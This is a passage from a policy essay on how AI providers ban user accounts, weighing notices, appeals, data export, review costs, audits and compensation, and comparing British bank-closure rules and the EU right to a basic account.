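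The Santa Clara Principles let companies omit notices for spam, phishing and malware, as long as their published rules mention the exception. This exception is broader than necessary, because a provider can keep its detection method secret and still send every banned account a two-line notice with the category of violation and a link to appeal.

### Milder sanctions and access during an appeal

Warnings work on people who want to keep their accounts, but someone who registers 1,000 accounts gets 1,000 first warnings and can treat each one as a signal to move to the next account. A provider can address this by considering each account's history. A subscriber of two years might get a warning, then a day of slower service, then a suspension, while a new account that sends phishing messages loses access immediately. Criminals buy and steal old accounts, so an old account should lose this advantage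 if its behaviour suddenly changes. Honest newcomers would be treated less leniently, but they usually have less stored work to lose.

A service-level restriction has a different weakness, since an offender can carry on in another product. If Anthropic blocked someone from its coding agent for writing malware, they could ask for the same code in an ordinary chat. This kind of restriction works best when the problem is limited to one product, such as an agent that overloads the service. Google already restricts individual features of its search engine. It says most requests for review take around two business days, according to *Public Data. Public Sources*, No AI Lockout's collection of companies' disclosures.

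Limited access during an appeal could let the translator meet her deadline, but it would also reward people for filing hopeless appeals. In the first half of 2026, 398,000 people appealed Claude bans, and about 356,000 of them didn't win. If everyone had kept access during their appeals, those 356,000 people could have continued using Claude too.

A provider could reduce the risk by letting most banned users read their old conversations but not start new ones. It could also offer a basic chat, with low limits and no agents, to established users accused of something minor. The translator wouldn't qualify for the basic chat because OpenAI suspects her of planning a bombing. Partial access would also be a poor substitute for having somebody read her explanation quickly.

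### Getting data out

Allowing banned users to export their data protects innocent users without letting anyone keep using the model. The main danger is that a thief who has broken into the translator's account could export all her conversations, so OpenAI should confirm her identity first. It also can't return illegal images. Neither problem justifies withholding the rest of her work once she has proved who she is.

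Export rights also need a limit on how soon providers can delete data. If a provider deletes a closed account's data after 30 days but takes 40 to decide the appeal, the user can win and get back an empty account. The provider should keep the data until the appeal is decided or the time for appealing has passed, and tell the user when it will be deleted.

Amy's father reportedly found no way to view or export his conversations. Anthropic normally allows exports after a ban, so it either restricted his access to them or failed to make the option clear. A ban notice stating whether the user can export their conversations, and if not, why, would at least make clear which happened.

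### The cost of human review

Spending 20 minutes on each of Anthropic's 398,000 appeals would take about 133,000 hours. A reviewer who spends 800 hours of a half-year on appeals, and the rest on training, meetings and holidays, can decide 2,400, so Anthropic would need about 166 reviewers. At an assumed $50 per hour of review, the work would cost $6.6 million per half-year, or roughly $17 an appeal.

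That $17 is nearly a month's revenue from a $20 subscription, and free users pay nothing towards it. But a company of Anthropic's size can afford it. Stewart estimates that handling a dispute over an American credit report costs $5 to $10, so $17 is a fairly generous budget by comparison.

Reviewing all 11.4 million bans would be much harder. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 950,000 hours, require nearly 1,190 people and cost $47.5 million. Five minutes would also be too short for the difficult cases, since a reviewer could barely read the translator's chapter in that time, let alone the conversation around it.

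Giving every case the same time is wasteful, however. A provider could sort appeals by how much the user stands to lose and how strong the evidence is. The groups and times below are invented, but they add up to Anthropic's 398,000 appeals:

| Type of appeal | Appeals | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| New free accounts with strong evidence of mass registration | 250,000 | 3 | 12,500 |
| Failed identity, age or location checks | 70,000 | 8 | 9,333 |
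| Established accounts that a classifier flagged for their content | 60,000 | 45 | 45,000 |
| Whole organisations, and accusations of serious crime | 18,000 | 90 | 27,000 |
| Total | 398,000 | | 93,833 |

This takes about 117 reviewers instead of 166, even though the translator's case now gets an hour and a half instead of 20 minutes. The provider could use some of the savings to review certain bans before making them permanent. Suppose 3% of the 11.4 million bans, or 342,000, involve established accounts and rest on disputable evidence. Spending 20 minutes on each would take 114,000 hours, or another 143 reviewers. The total would be about 260 reviewers, less than a quarter of the number needed to spend five minutes on every ban.

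Sorting appeals can go wrong in the same way as the original decision. Noah Dunnagan, whose account Google mistook for part of a batch of accounts, might have been put in the group that gets a three-minute review, though the age of his account should have moved him out of it. To catch such mistakes, the provider could give 2,000 randomly chosen appeals from that group a full 20-minute review. That would take 667 hours, less than one person's working hours for the half-year.

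The estimates also assume that people don't appeal more often. If better reviews raised the share of bans appealed from 3.5% to 7%, the 133,000 hours would double. People could also use scripts to file far more appeals, so it makes sense to group accounts that one operator seems to control and decide their appeals together. Google Ads discourages repeated appeals by no longer processing them once an advertiser files too many.

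Google Ads also offers some evidence that large companies don't need weeks to review appeals. In November 2025, Google announced that it was resolving 99% of advertisers' appeals within 24 hours and had cut incorrect suspensions by over 80%, as No AI Lockout reports. However, these are Google's own figures, a fast answer may still be wrong, and advertisers are worth more to Google than most users.

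Small providers would have more trouble with fixed costs, such as lawyers, auditors and a testing system like Stewart's, than with reviewing appeals. A start-up that bans 1,000 accounts in half a year would get about 35 appeals at Anthropic's rate, and could review them all in 12 hours. The Santa Clara Principles direct their detailed requirements at the largest or most mature companies and offer them to smaller ones as guidance. A law could instead require all providers to give reasons and human review, but require audits and testing systems only from large ones.

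### Outside review, audits and compensation

An internal reviewer works for the company that made the mistake. The Santa Clara Principles say that independent review may become important in the long term, while Abiri would let users appeal a private company's refusal to an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator. Providers can reasonably object to paying for a second round of hopeless cases. Suppose 5% of the 356,000 people who didn't win an appeal went to an outside body that charged the provider €95 a case, as Appeals Centre Europe did at its launch. The provider would pay about €1.7 million for 17,800 reviews, much less than the internal appeals would cost.

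The more serious problem is a lack of evidence. Appeals Centre Europe has had to decide thousands of disputes without evidence from the platforms. Outside reviewers would need the power to demand the provider's record of the case, and a duty to keep detection methods and other people's data confidential. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service has more power than the EU's dispute bodies because its decisions bind the company if the customer accepts them.

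Outside review can correct individual bans, but only an audit can show how many innocent people never appeal. The Santa Clara Principles call for figures on the accuracy of automated systems, broken down by language and type of content. They also call for the number of accounts a company restored without an appeal, which would have shown how many people OpenAI wrongly suspended on 5 June. A provider might object that publishing the categories where its systems are least accurate would show criminals which ones to exploit. It could publish figures for broad groups such as "fraud" and "violence", and give the details only to a regulator.

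A company that publishes an honest audit can look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing, which is a good argument for requiring audits of every large provider.

Compensation is the hardest measure to design. Full liability for lost business could deter a provider from banning anyone who earns money with its product, including successful fraudsters. It would also give the provider a reason to deny its mistakes, since each admission would cost money. A small fixed payment avoids most of these problems. If Anthropic had paid $20 for each of the 42,000 bans it overturned in early 2026, it would have spent $840,000.

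Even a $20 payment gives a reviewer's employer a slight reason to prefer rejecting appeals. The law could counter this by requiring a larger payment, perhaps $100, when an outside body overturns a ban that the provider upheld. The provider would then save money by correcting its own mistakes early. A translator who lost a €900 job would still have to prove that loss separately.

### How organisations resist challenges

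Even a well-designed right may achieve little if companies resist it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes over AI systems and found six common responses. Organisations denied responsibility, denied or played down the harm, restricted who could challenge them, defended the algorithm as the best choice, kept information secret, or made small concessions and delayed the rest.

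Some of these responses are easy to recognise in account bans. OpenAI's ban on class actions restricts challenges, and its refusal to describe what rvarella had supposedly done kept the evidence secret. Restoring one account without fixing the classifier is a small concession. In Arkansas, officials made exceptions for individual plaintiffs whose home-care hours an algorithm had cut, but resisted a wider audit. An AI provider could do the same with users whose complaints go viral. But an organisation may deny responsibility because it isn't responsible, so matching the list doesn't prove that a company is behaving badly.

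Pi and colleagues found that disputes ended quickly when the harm was obvious, one institution was clearly responsible, and it had an easy alternative. Britain withdrew its 2020 algorithm for grading school-leavers within the year, for example, because it could use teachers' assessments instead. Dunnagan's case fits this pattern, since everyone could see that Google had disabled his account and Google could easily restore it. The harm to the translator is just as real, but few people can see it.

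An Idaho case shows what can happen when the organisation has more to lose. The state cut people's disability support using a formula that it called a trade secret. The plaintiffs stopped trying to prove the formula wrong and argued instead that they had never had a meaningful chance to contest the cuts. They won a court-ordered replacement in 2017, but Idaho had still not fully introduced it by 2026. Banned AI users could likewise object that they were given no reasons, without knowing how the classifier works. They would also need a regulator to check that the provider changes its process after losing.

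The study relies on public sources, so it probably overrepresents disputes that attracted lawyers or journalists. Cases in which a company quietly corrected its mistake would be much less likely to appear.

### Bank accounts as a model

Banks also close accounts on suspicion, worry about teaching criminals to avoid detection, and operate under laws that limit what they can tell customers. Britain nevertheless tightened its rules on closures through HM Treasury's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*. For open-ended contracts that began on or after 28 April 2026, a bank must normally give 90 days' notice and reasons "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand the closure. It must also explain how to complain, including any right to go to the ombudsman. Customers with older contracts keep the previous minimum of two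 months' notice.

The exceptions matter as much as the rule:

- A bank doesn't have to send any termination notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone used the service in connection with a serious crime, or if it can't complete the identity checks that money-laundering law requires.
- It can skip the 90 days, but must still send reasons without delay, if the customer commits certain offences against its staff, such as harassment, or gave false information without which it would not have opened the account.
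- If another law conflicts with the duty to give notice or reasons, the other law prevails.

The government first planned to require a reasonable belief in serious crime, but lowered this to reasonable grounds for suspicion after financial companies said the test would be too hard to meet. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025) to the regulations estimated that the changes would cost providers £76.1 million over ten years. The government didn't exempt small companies, because customers would then have different rights depending on their provider and might not know which applied. That argument is strong for AI too, since banned users need reasons whatever the provider's size.

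Copying these rules for AI would greatly help someone who loses a subscription over a disputed payment or a misunderstood term. It might not help the translator, whom OpenAI suspects of planning a bombing, because an exception for suspected serious crime would remove both the notice period and the duty to give reasons. The exception makes sense while a provider is stopping an immediate danger, but an innocent person accused of something terrible most needs to know why. An AI law could waive advance notice in such cases and still require the provider to give reasons after the ban, unless disclosing them would be unlawful or would seriously damage an investigation.

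A 90-day notice period is also too long for most AI bans. The Treasury chose 90 days for bank accounts because people and businesses need somewhere to receive wages and pay suppliers, and may struggle to find another bank in time. An AI customer can often find another provider in an afternoon. But someone whose product runs on one company's API might need 90 days to rewrite and test it, so the notice period could reasonably depend on how hard it is to switch providers.

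The EU goes further by giving people a right to an account. Under the Payment Accounts Directive of 2014, anyone legally resident in the EU can open a basic payment account, including people without a fixed address. A bank must refuse if opening the account would break money-laundering law, and a country may let it refuse someone who already has a usable account there. The bank can close a basic account only on listed grounds, such as deliberate use for illegal purposes, false information or two years without a transaction. It can close the account immediately in the first two cases but must otherwise give at least two months' notice. After leaving the EU, Britain kept a version of this system in which the Treasury designates the banks that must offer basic accounts.

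### Is AI access an essential service?

No AI Lockout argues that AI has become part of the "daily infrastructure" of school and work, and compares losing access to it to being barred from a library. The comparison is reasonable for a student whose classmates all use AI to help them understand their homework, or a translator whose clients assume she uses it when they set deadlines. If access is that important, a provider shouldn't be able to withdraw it as casually as a shop turns away a customer.

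The main argument against a duty to serve everyone is that users can switch. Someone without a bank account may be unable to receive a salary, but someone banned from ChatGPT can try Claude, Gemini or a model that runs on their own computer. Such a duty would also make it harder to exclude people who want help with weapons or fraud. It could also favour the largest companies, which can more easily afford the compliance work.

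Switching providers only partly makes up for a ban, because the new provider won't have the translator's old conversations or a custom chatbot that her clients use. If providers began sharing lists of banned people, as companies already share hashes of illegal images, one mistaken ban could also prevent a user from switching at all. There is no evidence that AI providers share such lists of ordinary customers now, but a law could prohibit the practice, or give users a right to have errors corrected, before it becomes common.

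Users' ability to switch providers is a weak argument against requiring AI companies to give reasons, hear appeals and let users export their data, since these protections help people whether or not they move. Britain requires banks to explain account closures even though banks compete for customers. The ability to switch is a much stronger argument against forcing a particular company to keep a customer. Even the EU's right to a basic bank account doesn't usually guarantee an account at the bank a customer chooses, because a country only has to make sure that enough banks offer one.

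An equivalent right to AI might give the translator a text service from some provider, with no agents and a modest daily allowance. It would not restore her ChatGPT account or her conversations. A fair appeal and a data export would help her more than recognition of AI as an essential service.

The case for guaranteed access is stronger when someone other than the user chooses the provider. If a university requires students to complete coursework in ChatGPT, a banned student can't just switch to Claude. The university could fix this by accepting work done with another tool, and OpenAI would not have to restore the account.
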